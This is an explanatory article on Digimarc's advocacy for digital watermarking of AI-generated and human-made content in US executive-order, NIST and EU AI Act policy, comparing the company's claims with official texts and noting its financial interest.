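# Digimarc's advocacy for watermarking in US and EU AI policy

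## Digimarc, digital watermarks and the US order of October 2023

Digimarc Corporation, an American technology company based in Beaverton, Oregon, sells digital watermarking, which hides information in pictures, recordings, videos and printed packages so that software can read it but people usually cannot see or hear it. The company dates from 1995 and made its name mainly in protecting banknotes. In 2022 and 2023, generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, came into mass use, and governments began to look for ways to tell its output from photographs and recordings of real events. Digimarc considered the technology it had sold for decades to be part of the solution. Since October 2023 it has pressed officials and legislators in the United States and the European Union to write watermarking into their rules on AI-generated content. The first occasion was an executive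 order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

### The company

For almost thirty years, a consortium of central banks has paid Digimarc to develop and maintain a system against digital counterfeiting, which lets imaging software and equipment recognise a protected banknote and block its reproduction. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the company calls this the first commercially successful large-scale use of its technology and says hundreds of billions of protected notes are in circulation. The consortium is still by far Digimarc's largest customer, supplying 41% of its revenue in 2025 under a contract that runs to the end of 2029.

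The rest of the business is mainly software subscriptions for companies. Retailers and manufacturers use Digimarc's marks on packaging to catch swapped products at the checkout, expose counterfeit goods and tampered gift cards, and sort plastic waste. The company also offers tools for digital files that trace leaks, follow pirated copies, monitor royalties and establish provenance (the origin and history of a piece of content). Its work on AI policy concerns provenance, one of the ten products it lists.

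Other organisations have built Digimarc's inventions into their own systems. The company's short policy brief, *Digital Watermarking’s Role in GenAI Regulation*, cites the anti-piracy standard for Blu-ray discs, the measurement of television and radio audiences by Nielsen and Arbitron, and the authentication of most US driving licences.

Digimarc is small for a firm with that record. Its revenue in 2025 was $33.9 million, 12% less than the year before, and its net loss was $32.3 million. At the end of the year it had 110 full-time employees, 57 of them in research, development and engineering, and about 720 patents and pending applications. A legal duty to watermark AI output would enlarge a market in which Digimarc has a product and, through its patents, a claim to license fees. The company tells investors that changes in government regulation may affect its competitive position, and that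 some rivals have greater political resources. Its technical arguments may still be right, but its financial interest is a reason to check them against sources with less to gain.

Digimarc (2026) announced on 8 June 2026 that Paul Carreiro, who had spent more than 25 years in enterprise software, would become chief executive on 6 July. He replaced Riley McCormack, who had led the company since before the policy campaign began and who kept his seat on the board. Five weeks into Carreiro's tenure, Digimarc (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $7.4 million, down from $8.0 million a year earlier, and $8.8 million in cash and securities. Carreiro's statement on the results mentioned a growing sales pipeline in retail and consumer packaged goods and the trust of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, the banknote consortium, but not AI-generated content. It is unclear how much of McCormack's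 interest in the subject the company will retain under Carreiro.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street. The camera saves the picture as a grid of coloured dots, called pixels. In the same file it stores metadata, which is information about the file such as the date, the exposure and perhaps the location. Because the metadata is separate from the pixels, a program can delete it without changing how the picture looks.

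At the newspaper, an editor crops the photograph and runs it through watermarking software. The software makes very small changes to pixels all over the image, in a pattern that encodes a number, say 48213. This is called embedding. Digimarc has described its marks as generally imperceptible to people but quick for computers and phones to detect. If the pattern repeats across the picture, a later crop can leave enough of it to read. Robustness is how well a mark survives cropping, compression, editing and deliberate attack, which varies a good deal between methods.

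The newspaper's software then writes a manifest, a structured record of the picture's origin and changes, including the camera, date and crop. The best-known format is the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body to which Digimarc belongs. The public sees C2PA manifests under the name Content Credentials. The manifest includes a hash, a short string of characters computed from the image data that changes if even one pixel does. The watermark must be embedded before the software computes the hash, because embedding changes the pixels. The newspaper signs the whole record with a cryptographic key, so any later alteration breaks the signature. One copy of the signed manifest is stored in the file, and another goes into an online database under the number 48213.

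A reader now posts the photograph on a social media site. To save space, the site shrinks and recompresses it and discards everything in the file except the picture, so anyone who downloads the photograph from the site gets it without the manifest. The number 48213 is still in the pixels. A detector, the software that finds and reads watermarks, extracts the number and uses it to retrieve the manifest from the database. The reader can then see who signed the manifest and what the editor did to the picture.

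The signature on the recovered manifest still proves that the newspaper wrote it. But the hash no longer matches, because the site's compression altered the pixels, so the watermark is now the main link between the manifest and the image. Someone who managed to copy the watermark into a different picture would send the detector to the same manifest. This attack, called forgery or spoofing, is a separate problem from removal, because a mark that is very hard to erase may still be easy to copy.

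Digimarc describes its identifier as "deterministic" and free of false positives, presumably in contrast to software that estimates the probability that AI made an unmarked image. A detector can make accidental readings very rare by checking what it reads against an error-detecting code, but whether the rate is zero would have to be tested. The claim also does not cover forgery, in which the detector correctly reads a genuine identifier from an image it doesn't belong to.

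The number means little on its own because the information it refers to is in the database. An AI company could put a generated image through the same procedure, with a manifest that names the model instead of the camera, and the result would be the same kind of watermark. According to Digimarc, the identifier can stand for ownership, authenticity, provenance or copyright, and the detection software returns only the attributes that the program or device is authorised to receive. Whoever runs the database therefore has some say over what each reader can learn.

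The reader of the flood photograph benefits only if the browser, phone or site has a detector for this particular watermark, since one company's software generally can't read another's. Someone must also keep the database running for as long as the photograph circulates, possibly for decades, so whether the system works depends partly on the operator's finances. The parties also need to agree on a format for the manifest and on how a detector learns which database to consult.

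Digimarc's older successes met these conditions because somebody could arrange both the marking and the detection. Central banks decide what goes on a banknote, and they persuaded makers of imaging products to build in the detector. An audience-measurement firm can supply the encoder to the broadcaster and the meter to the household. Nobody can do this on the open web, where the companies that generate images, the sites that display them and the makers of browsers and phones are often different firms with different interests. The long record with banknotes is good evidence that watermarks can work at scale, but weaker evidence that they will work among parties who have not agreed to look for them.

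### What the order required

The order of October 2023 dealt with AI as a whole, from biological weapons to visas for engineers, and watermarking was a small part of it. Biden (2023), in *Executive Order 14110*, promised to help develop labelling and provenance mechanisms so that Americans could determine when content is generated by AI "and when it is not". The second half of that promise is harder to keep, because the absence of an AI label does not show that a photograph is real. To establish that, somebody has to mark or sign real photographs too.

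The definition of watermarking in section 3 is narrower than the promise. It covers embedding information, "which is typically difficult to remove", into outputs created by AI to verify their authenticity, provenance, modifications or conveyance. It excludes the flood photograph and banknotes because AI did not create them. In other respects the definition is loose. It includes text as well as photos, video and audio, and it does not require the mark to be invisible, so a logo stamped across an image might qualify. The words on removal seem to exclude ordinary metadata, but the order does not specify how difficult removal must be.

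The order defines synthetic content more broadly than AI output, as information that has been significantly modified or generated by algorithms, "including by AI". Read literally, this definition covers a photograph heavily retouched with conventional software.

The tasks are in section 4.5, with one more in section 10.1. The order assigned them to the Secretary of Commerce, to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the work of federal agencies for the president, and to the council that writes federal purchasing rules.

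| Provision | Who had to act | Task | Content concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, within 240 days | Report on standards, tools and practices for authenticating content and tracking its provenance, for labelling synthetic content ("such as using watermarking") and for detecting it | AI output, and digital content generally |
| 4.5(b) | Secretary of Commerce with OMB, within 180 days of the report | Guidance on existing tools and practices for authentication and detection | AI output, and digital content generally |
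| 4.5(c) | OMB, within 180 days of that guidance | Guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating what they produce or publish | The federal government's own content, synthetic or not |
| 4.5(d) | Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, no deadline | Consider amending the purchasing rules to reflect the guidance | Federal purchases |
| 10.1(b)(viii)(C) | OMB, within 150 days | Recommendations to agencies on reasonable steps to watermark or otherwise label generative AI output | AI output in federal agencies |

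The Commerce report also had to cover how to prevent AI from producing child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people, how to test software for all these purposes, and how to audit and maintain synthetic content.

None of these provisions required private companies to embed watermarks or look for them. Biden asked officials to study the tools for handling synthetic content and then to advise. Elsewhere, the same order did bind companies. Section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training runs, security measures and safety test results.

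The most concrete plans concerned the government's own material. Section 4.5(c) was meant to strengthen public confidence in official digital content, and it would have had agencies authenticate genuine photographs and recordings as well as label artificial ones. This is similar to the example of the flood photograph, with an agency instead of a newspaper. The purchasing rules may have mattered more to a watermark vendor because they could have led to contracts based on the guidance, but the council was only required to consider changing them.

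The first three tasks in section 4.5 of the order had to be done in sequence. If each had taken until its deadline, they would have lasted 600 days in total, and the guidance to agencies would have come out in June 2025. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under it. The revocation ended the instruction to OMB to write its labelling guidance for agencies, the duty to keep the Commerce guidance up to date and the request to reconsider the purchasing rules. It did not remove any watermarking duty from AI companies, because the order had never imposed one. It also did not withdraw NIST AI 100-4, a non-binding report on synthetic content that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, had published in November 2024.

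By then, other legislatures had already taken up the question. In 2024, California considered a watermarking bill, AB 3211, but did not pass it. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August that year, with Article 50, its rule on marking AI-generated content, due to apply from 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply followed in June 2026.

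## What Digimarc asked of the US government

On the day Biden signed the order, Digimarc (2023) gave it full support in a two-paragraph press release and referred readers to a longer text by its chief executive. *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack, 2023) praised the order, asked for much more than it contained, and explained what the company thinks a watermark is. According to Digimarc, the White House quoted the commentary in an official statement.

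In late November McCormack took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum on transparency, intellectual property and copyright. It was one of a series led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three other senators. *The need for standardization and ubiquity in the use of digital watermarks* (McCormack, 2023) repeated much of the October text and added a plan to put watermarking software on phones, computers and televisions.

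### The requests and the reasons for them

McCormack wanted standards for the watermarking tools themselves. He told the senators that companies were using the word for things that were not watermarks, and that real watermarks varied widely in quality. He compared the mislabeled products to a "Beware of Dog" sign that somebody calls a lock, and real watermarks to locks ranging from a hook on a screen door to a deadbolt on a steel one. If a law or a company promises "watermarking" without specifying what the mark must withstand, a vendor can meet the promise with a mark that ordinary compression would erase. Large technology companies had recently committed to watermarking the output of their AI systems. McCormack called this a necessary step, provided that the marks met baseline specifications from a body such as NIST.

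McCormack also wanted marks on content that people make, because anyone who means to deceive can use a generator that adds no mark. He argued that no reliable system of authenticity has ever worked by marking only the fakes. Central banks, for example, put security features into real banknotes rather than expecting counterfeiters to label fake ones. Photographers and publishers would therefore need easy access to marking tools wherever they create, edit or distribute their work, and they could use the same marks to claim copyright. He described marking as optional for human creators, so an unmarked picture would remain ambiguous for a long time, and the benefit would grow only as more creators took part.

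McCormack argued that marks must be detected to be useful, and he asked for detectors in two places. Detectors on the devices where people view content would show them where it came from. Detectors at AI companies would check material before it went into training, so that a developer would learn of a copyright claim before using the work. McCormack wrote of preventing "inadvertent" use, since a mark can show a developer that a work has an owner, but the law determines whether the developer must then leave it alone. In the Senate paper, he added that marks could also help developers guard against model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when models learn from the output of other models.

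Digimarc's most ambitious request was to build both watermark embedding and detection into devices. McCormack argued that AI generators, social networks, apps and websites are too numerous and too international for all of them to adopt watermarking, and that each one that doesn't leaves a loophole. People might come to trust a system with many loopholes, and he thought false certainty does more damage than uncertainty. Because everybody creates and views digital content on a device, he considered devices the most reliable place to achieve full coverage.

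Manufacturers would add the software to one of the updates they already send out every few months. Synthetic content would receive a mark from then on, and human creators could add one when they published their work. Whenever an app or browser displayed marked content, the device would read the mark and could notify the viewer. McCormack wrote that if manufacturers agreed, the technology could be ready for billions of devices "within a matter of weeks".

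McCormack did not explain the most important step in the plan, which is how a phone or computer would recognise that a picture from an uncooperative generator was synthetic and needed a mark. It is also unclear whether he was asking Congress to compel manufacturers. He described what would happen if they agreed, but ended by calling for "enforceable guardrails" on AI and the tools meant to safeguard it.

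### Five characteristics of a watermark

Both texts contain the same list of five characteristics that a digital watermark must have:

1. *Covert and machine readable.* Software reads the mark, and people almost always cannot see or hear it.
2. *Immutable.* Once the mark is in the content, nobody can change the information it carries, and it passes through every file format and distribution channel.
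3. *Ubiquitous.* The mark covers the whole picture or recording, which makes it harder to damage or cut out. A visible logo of that size would spoil the picture.
4. *Redundant.* The detector can still read the mark after the content has suffered considerable damage.
5. *Secure.* The mark shares its information only in encrypted form, and its makers do not use open-source technology.

Ubiquity and redundancy together would let a detector read the number in the flood photograph even after someone had cropped the marked picture.

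In October, McCormack claimed that all five were necessary to fulfil the order's definition of watermarking. This was incorrect, because the definition requires information that is "typically difficult to remove" but does not mention invisibility, encryption or open-source software. In November he claimed instead that all five were necessary for the integrity of the system, which is an engineering judgement and more defensible.

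NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the final version of AI 100-4, has a comparable list of seven attributes. NIST says a good watermark is accurately detectable, robust, secure, efficient to compute, low in distortion, large enough in capacity for its purpose, and minimally disruptive to the people who use it. Ubiquity and redundancy are ways to achieve what NIST calls robustness. But software can alter a picture only so much before people notice, so repeating a message many times leaves less room for a long one. Digimarc's usual design suits this trade-off, because a short identifier can repeat many times while the longer record stays in a database.

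NIST's list includes error rates and forgery, which have no clear counterpart in Digimarc's. NIST expects every detector of covert marks to produce some false positives and some false negatives. It treats forgery as part of security. Encryption hides what a mark contains, but someone might still copy the whole encrypted mark into another picture. NIST suggests that cryptographic authentication of the embedded data could make forgery harder, though it would use some of the mark's capacity.

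### Signed metadata and open-source marks

McCormack distinguished watermarks from metadata because people were using one word for both. Anyone can delete a file's metadata and insert false metadata in its place. He argued that a cryptographic signature does not make this any harder, so signed metadata is not "difficult to remove" and does not meet the order's definition.

He is right about removal, since a signature cannot keep the manifest in the file. But his argument about replacement omits that a forger who attaches a new manifest to the flood photograph cannot sign it as the newspaper without the newspaper's key. NIST explains that software that checks signatures against a list of trusted issuers can detect that an unknown party signed the substitute. This protection depends on someone making that check, and it does not help a reader who receives a file with no manifest.

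Whether signed metadata met the definition of a watermark also mattered less than McCormack implied, because the order requested a study of authentication and provenance that covered signed metadata either way.

McCormack recommended using watermarks together with metadata. If a file loses its copy of the metadata manifest, he said, the watermark can be used to find the correct one. He ranked the watermark as the most critical layer because without it the manifest has no lasting connection to the picture.

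His only argument against open-source watermarks was that open-source technology "introduces system risk caused by bad actors". Presumably he meant that attackers who can read the code can work out how to erase or imitate the mark. NIST describes a similar trade-off between public watermarks, where everyone has access to everything needed for detection, and private ones, which only selected parties can read. Public marks spread more easily because anybody can build a detector, but they also let attackers forge a mark or alter a picture repeatedly until the detector no longer finds one. Private marks require everybody to trust whoever holds the detection tools, and that party may become a bottleneck.

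This supports part of McCormack's case, but making a watermark's code open source doesn't make the watermark public, because a developer can publish the program and keep its key secret. His own plan for devices would give every phone owner, including attackers, a working detector, even if the code stayed closed. NIST warns specifically about detectors that people can query without limit. A ban on open-source marks would also shut out free competitors to Digimarc, which is a reason to want more than his one-sentence argument for it.

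### The statement compared with the order

McCormack quoted the order's definition of watermarking as "the act of embedding information which is typically difficult to remove (…)". The ellipsis replaces most of the sentence, which continues "into outputs created by AI" and then lists examples of such outputs and the purposes of marking them (Federal Register, 2023). The limit to AI outputs excludes photographs and recordings that people make, which is the content McCormack wanted to add. He may have shortened the sentence only to save space, but anyone who read only his version would think the definition covered the company's whole programme.

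He also applauded the administration for seeing the value of authentication and provenance for "all digital content, both synthetic and non-synthetic". The closest passage in the order is the opening of section 4.5, where one aim is to show whether digital content, synthetic or not, is authentic and where it came from, but only if the content is "produced by the Federal Government or on its behalf". This aim would cover a federal agency's photograph of the flood but not the newspaper's.

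Digimarc's reading has some support, because the tasks under that opening are broader than the opening itself. One task told the Secretary of Commerce to report on "authenticating content and tracking its provenance", without limiting the report to government material, and NIST interpreted it broadly when it wrote AI 100-4. The phrase "all digital content" therefore fits the study of tools that the order required, but not its plans for labelling and authentication, which covered only the government's own content.

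McCormack also gave the order too much credit on standards. He welcomed a mandate for the Secretary of Commerce to create them, but Section 4.5 required only a report and guidance, not a watermarking standard. He had a stronger case when he criticised the order for discussing the detection of synthetic content but not of authentic content. The list of tasks includes the first but not the second, although officials could hardly study authentication without considering how to read the marks.

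### Digimarc and NIST

Digimarc (2024) announced on 8 February 2024 that it had joined the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 200 companies, universities and civil society organisations that NIST had set up to support work on safe AI. Digimarc's chief technology officer, Tony Rodriguez, promised to contribute solutions and help with collaboration across industries, but the announcement didn't include a specific project. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It is unclear whether Digimarc's membership led to any work on watermarking.

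On 29 April 2024 NIST asked for comments on a draft of AI 100-4 by 2 June. It lists a comment from "Digimark", received on the last day. A search did not find the text of the comment, so what the company asked for in it is unknown. However, Digimarc's earlier requests are known, and NIST's treatment of those subjects before and after the consultation can be compared.

| Subject of Digimarc's request | NIST, draft of April 2024 | NIST, final version of November 2024 |
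|---|---|---|
| Standards | International standards can promote adoption and interoperability | The same, in almost the same words |
| Human-made content | Provenance tracking can apply to synthetic and non-synthetic content | Adds that it can record that a camera or another non-AI tool made the content |
| Copyright | Summary includes asserting ownership among the uses; copyright problems appear among the harms | Neither appears in those places; copyright protection remains as an example in an appendix |
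| Detection | A covert mark's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of detectors | Adds that covert marks are useful only if detectors can find them |
| Watermark as a link to metadata | Explains how digital fingerprints can link content to outside metadata | Adds embedded identifiers as another way to look it up |
| Devices | No forecast in the summary | Most techniques "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices" |

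The new passage on embedded identifiers essentially describes the tether McCormack had recommended. The forecast about mobile devices weakens his case because it is hard to reconcile with deployment in a matter of weeks, though it concerns most of the techniques NIST reviewed, not watermarking in particular. Copyright is less prominent in the second version than in the first. Neither version's part on watermarking takes up his proposal to check for marks before AI training.

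No source attributes any of these changes to Digimarc. Adobe, the C2PA and the authentication company Truepic also commented on the draft. Verance (2024), a competitor that supplies watermarks for broadcast television, made a case similar to Digimarc's, telling NIST that authenticating non-synthetic media was as important in practice as authenticating synthetic media.

NIST also became more doubtful about how well watermarks resist attack. In April, it described attacks on the more robust kinds, such as marks that use cryptography, as comparatively difficult. By November, it had concluded that researchers had consistently found most current schemes vulnerable to removal. For images, it cited experiments and a mathematical proof that an attacker can add random noise to a picture until the watermark is gone, then remove the noise to reconstruct a clean copy. The proof applies to any watermark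 that keeps the picture close, pixel by pixel, to an unmarked original, which would normally include a mark added to an existing photograph.

NIST left open how far the effort and computing power required would deter attackers, and it did not report testing Digimarc's product. The finding still fits poorly with the word "immutable", at least if McCormack meant that the mark cannot be removed.

An appendix to the final version lists SAFE, Digimarc's tool for embedding and detecting watermarks, among several dozen technical tools. NIST says that such a mention does not imply recommendation or endorsement.

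### Registered lobbying

Digimarc also hired lobbyists. In May 2024, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Digimarc*, a page in a database of federal disclosures, listed Timothy Hannegan, Jay Sulzmann and Daniella Landau. Sulzmann had worked for Senator Johnny Isakson and Representative Wally Herger. The page also listed the Senate, the Commerce Department and the White House Office, where legislators and officials were then considering rules on AI content.

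The page lists three Senate bills: Amy Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act; Pete Ricketts's Advisory for AI-Generated Content Act; and John Thune's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. Lobbyists disclose the bills they work on whether the client wants to pass, change or stop them, so the list does not show that Digimarc supported these bills.

Such lists can also contain errors. An older page, ProPublica's *Lobbying by Digimarc Corporations (formerly thomas gann)*, lists two 2008 bills on orphan works, which are copyrighted works whose owners cannot be found. Those bills are relevant to Digimarc because it sells ways to identify owners. But the page also lists a bill on kidney disease education and another on commemorative coins for national parks, probably because the database matched a bill number to the wrong Congress. ProPublica's page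 on the AI lobbying does not include how much Digimarc spent.

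## Digimarc and the EU rules on marking AI-generated content

Marking AI output was voluntary under Biden's order, but Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires it for generative systems offered in the EU. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable (able to work across different companies' systems), robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, and uses authorised by law for fighting crime.

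Organisations that use generative AI, which the Act calls deployers, have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. If a newspaper published a realistic AI picture of a flooded street, the newspaper would have to label it and the AI company would have to have marked it already, but neither duty would apply to a real photograph of the flood.

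Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market. Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, on the day this grace period expired, that a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. By 5 December there was no sign of a fine or an investigation, but three days is too short to judge enforcement.

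### Digimarc's reading of the law

A month after Article 50 began to apply, *Making Generative AI Safer* (Guinard and Rodriguez, 2026) explained on Digimarc's blog how businesses could comply. Dom Guinard is a strategic adviser on C2PA, and Tony Rodriguez is the chief technology officer who had welcomed Digimarc's entry into the NIST consortium. They write for possible customers and invite readers to find out how Digimarc can help. Unlike McCormack in Washington, they do not ask lawmakers for anything.

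Guinard and Rodriguez argue that the EU AI Act doesn't dictate a marking method, and that a C2PA manifest qualifies as a machine-readable mark because it is signed metadata that can record the use of AI. But attached metadata alone "may not be sufficient" for the robustness requirement, so they recommend adding a watermark that can recover a lost manifest. They consider this combination a strong match for the Code of Practice.

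Guinard and Rodriguez summarize Article 50 accurately, including the four-month extension of the marking deadline to December, but they are less reliable on the rest of the Act. They write that compliance is mandatory for high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment tools and credit scoring, and list the duties as if they already applied. They don't mention that the Omnibus, the same regulation that extended the marking deadline, had postponed those duties six weeks earlier. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products.

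The post also says that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude have led the adoption of C2PA and watermarking to comply with the EU AI Act. It then introduces Article 50 as the reason the Act applies to "far more players", although the large platforms' marking duty also comes from Article 50. None of this weakens the argument about watermarks, but a company that used the post as a compliance guide could get its dates wrong.

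Guinard and Rodriguez promised a second post on the role of watermarking in C2PA and compliance. A search in early December found neither that post nor an earlier Digimarc statement devoted to the Act.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Digimarc is right that Article 50 names no method. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, cover the scope of the duties. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) expects the guidelines to be the main reference for the national authorities that enforce Article 50. The technical detail is in the Code. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission says signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies must show each authority that their own methods are adequate.

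The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, whose drafting was chaired by Bontcheva, Bechmann and other independent experts, asks for two layers of marking wherever the format allows it. Its premise is that no single technique yet meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online.

| AI output | Signed metadata | Imperceptible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
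| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required, except for very short text |
| Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, of more than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) | Impossible, because plain characters cannot carry it | Required, though it may be less reliable |
| Very short free-form text | Impossible | Not required |

One layer is enough for certain teaching products whose output cannot leave the device. Providers may also keep logs or use fingerprinting, which stores a compact description of each output for later comparison, but neither is enough alone. A provider may use a single technique instead of the two layers if it can prove that the technique performs as well.

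Guinard and Rodriguez wrote only that metadata alone might not be enough. Under the Code, it is not enough for images, audio or video. No US authority had come close to giving Digimarc this much support.

However, the Code doesn't require the feature Digimarc promotes, a watermark that leads back to a manifest. A watermark that only identified the company whose AI made the picture could be enough. The metadata only has to record whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Code encourages providers to add the name of the system, the company and the time of creation, but doesn't require it. If a website strips such minimal metadata from a picture, a simple watermark can still show that AI was used. Recovering the manifest matters more to a publisher that wants to preserve a picture's whole editing history. Digimarc's method fits the Code, but a customer interested only in compliance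 could probably use something simpler.

C2PA itself is in a stronger position. The Code doesn't name it, but IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news media, concluded that no other technology meets the criteria for the metadata layer. Signatories must follow established metadata standards from the start. Bontcheva and colleagues found no interoperability standard for watermarks that was ready to adopt, so providers can choose among competing watermarking technologies.

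The Code also contains much of what McCormack wanted on detection. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), compared the scheme to hallmarks on silver, which are useless if nobody can read them. Signatories must provide a free detector for each kind of mark they use, and it must be open to the public if the content is. They may limit detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists, because the results can be misleading. Small providers may charge heavy users. A provider that shuts down its own detector without replacing it must give the detector to the authorities so that they can still check old content. This partly addresses the problem of marks that remain in content after their operator is gone, though ordinary readers would lose access to the detector.

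McCormack's other requests were less successful. The Code encourages providers to offer detection software that runs on phones, but it places no duty on phone makers. It encourages, but does not require, signatories that run online platforms to preserve metadata. Article 50 also does not cover pictures that people make without AI. The EU based its rules on marking synthetic content, the approach that McCormack told the Senate had never produced a reliable system of authenticity.

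He had also asked for baseline specifications. The Code lists what marks should withstand, including compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, and it requires tests against deliberate removal and copying, but it sets no minimum score. Until recognised benchmarks exist, providers test against their own, so they have little reason to pay for a stronger watermark than they need to pass.

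### Digimarc's part in the Code and in C2PA

Guinard and Rodriguez say that Digimarc contributed to the Code. The European Commission confirms that developers of marking and detection techniques took part in the drafting, and its *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) reports that such developers attended the opening workshops in November 2025. Neither account names individual companies, which appear in separate lists of participants. Digimarc's claim is plausible, but these accounts don't confirm it or describe what the company may have contributed.

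Companies that sell marking technology can sign the providers' section of the Code to show that their products meet it. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of that section on 18 November, including the watermark vendors Trufo and ContentLens.ai. Digimarc was not on the list, but neither was Adobe, so we can't infer much from its absence. Still, signing would have given Digimarc's customers some assurance that the post does not.

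The other claim, made in Digimarc's *C2PA 2.1* (2024), is that the company co-chaired C2PA's watermarking task force with Adobe, and that this work led to three additions to the standard. A manifest can now record that somebody watermarked the content and which algorithm they used. A public list gives details of the supported watermarking technologies. A common web interface lets a browser or app request a lost manifest from a vendor's service. In the flood photograph example, a browser that has read the number 48213 could request the newspaper's record in the same way whichever vendor kept it.

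C2PA's list of technologies supports part of this account. Digimarc's watermark is the first of 28 entries, dated 17 May 2024, and the only watermark listed for text as well as images, audio and video. The entry doesn't specify what kind of text. The list shows that Digimarc was involved early, but not who chaired the task force. *Digital watermarking for interoperable and durable Content Credentials*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, is better evidence of a shared chair. It describes technical work that Adobe and Digimarc did together, but doesn't confirm that they shared the chair.

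### Secret watermarks in an open standard

In 2023 McCormack insisted that metadata is not a watermark and that nobody should make watermarks with open-source technology. Three years later Digimarc was promoting watermarks as part of an open standard built around metadata. These positions are mostly consistent. McCormack had already recommended layering watermarks and metadata, and Guinard and Rodriguez still distinguish between them. An open standard also doesn't require an open-source watermark. C2PA publishes the rules for declaring a watermark and retrieving a manifest, while Digimarc can keep its embedding method secret.

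McCormack called the watermark the most critical layer, but Guinard and Rodriguez later presented the signed manifest as the core and the watermark as a way to strengthen it. This change in emphasis suits Article 50, which requires machine-readable marks, because a signed manifest is such a mark.

McCormack's objection to open-source watermarks, part of his list of essential characteristics, is much harder to reconcile with Digimarc's later positions and actions. Within a year, Digimarc wrote that C2PA should be open to all vendors and to "open-source watermark technologies with their specific strengths". It then took part in a demonstration that depended on an open-source watermark.

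The demonstration put two watermarks in the same picture. One, from Digimarc or Adobe, held the identifier that leads to the manifest. The other, Adobe's open-source TrustMark, indicated whose identifier the picture contained. As the Content Authenticity Initiative describes it, a browser first reads TrustMark with open-source code and then loads the right decoder for the identifier; this decoder may be proprietary. The companies tested this with their own browser extensions, and Digimarc's is open source.

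The arrangement makes some sense as security. If a forger copied only the signpost into another picture, the browser would look for a Digimarc identifier and find none. Erasing the signpost could do more harm, because a browser that relied on it would not look for the Digimarc watermark, even if the watermark had survived. Digimarc may have decided that open-source marks are safe enough to point to an identifier but not to carry one. That would be reasonable, but it differs from the position McCormack gave the Senate, and Guinard and Rodriguez don't discuss the difference.

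In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues value open standards but allow proprietary watermarks. They also tell providers to protect their detectors where uncontrolled access could help an attacker, which was presumably McCormack's worry. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They may do this by using a public signpost much like the one Adobe and Digimarc demonstrated, adopting a common way of sending queries to the right detector, sharing a detector through a consortium, or finding a comparable solution.

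### Whose watermarks the AI providers chose

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the providers' section. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) points to C2PA and to SynthID, Google's own watermark. It also mentions partnerships with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, apparently to extend these tools beyond Google. Microsoft also has its own watermarks, InvisMark for images and video and WavMark for audio and video. Both have been on C2PA's list since October 2025.

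Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 12 August in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. According to the compliance firm Nemko Digital, Claude's text receives an imperceptible watermark, and supported files, including PNG and JPG images, receive signed metadata based on C2PA. Models launched in the EU since 2 August had marking from the start, while Anthropic was still adding it to older models. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) cites Meta's research demo of a tool that helps people check whether Meta AI made an image.

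None of the five is known to have named Digimarc as a supplier. Guinard and Rodriguez praise Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for adopting C2PA and watermarking, but don't claim that any of them uses Digimarc's technology. A contract could be confidential, though a company looking for customers would normally want to mention one that large.

The Code may make such contracts less likely. It encourages companies that develop AI models to build the watermark into the generation process, so that businesses using those models get marked output without buying anything else. Digimarc's best prospects are probably smaller providers with no watermark of their own, since the Code expressly allows them to use an outside specialist. Digimarc competes for those customers with the other vendors on C2PA's list and with Adobe's open-source TrustMark.

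## Where Digimarc and its critics disagree

Digimarc and its critics disagree about how well its watermark works and whether the law should extend marking to real content and to every device. The first question matters to smaller AI companies that need an outside watermark and to governments that take Digimarc's advice. Digimarc's financial interest complicates both disputes.

### How reliable watermarks are

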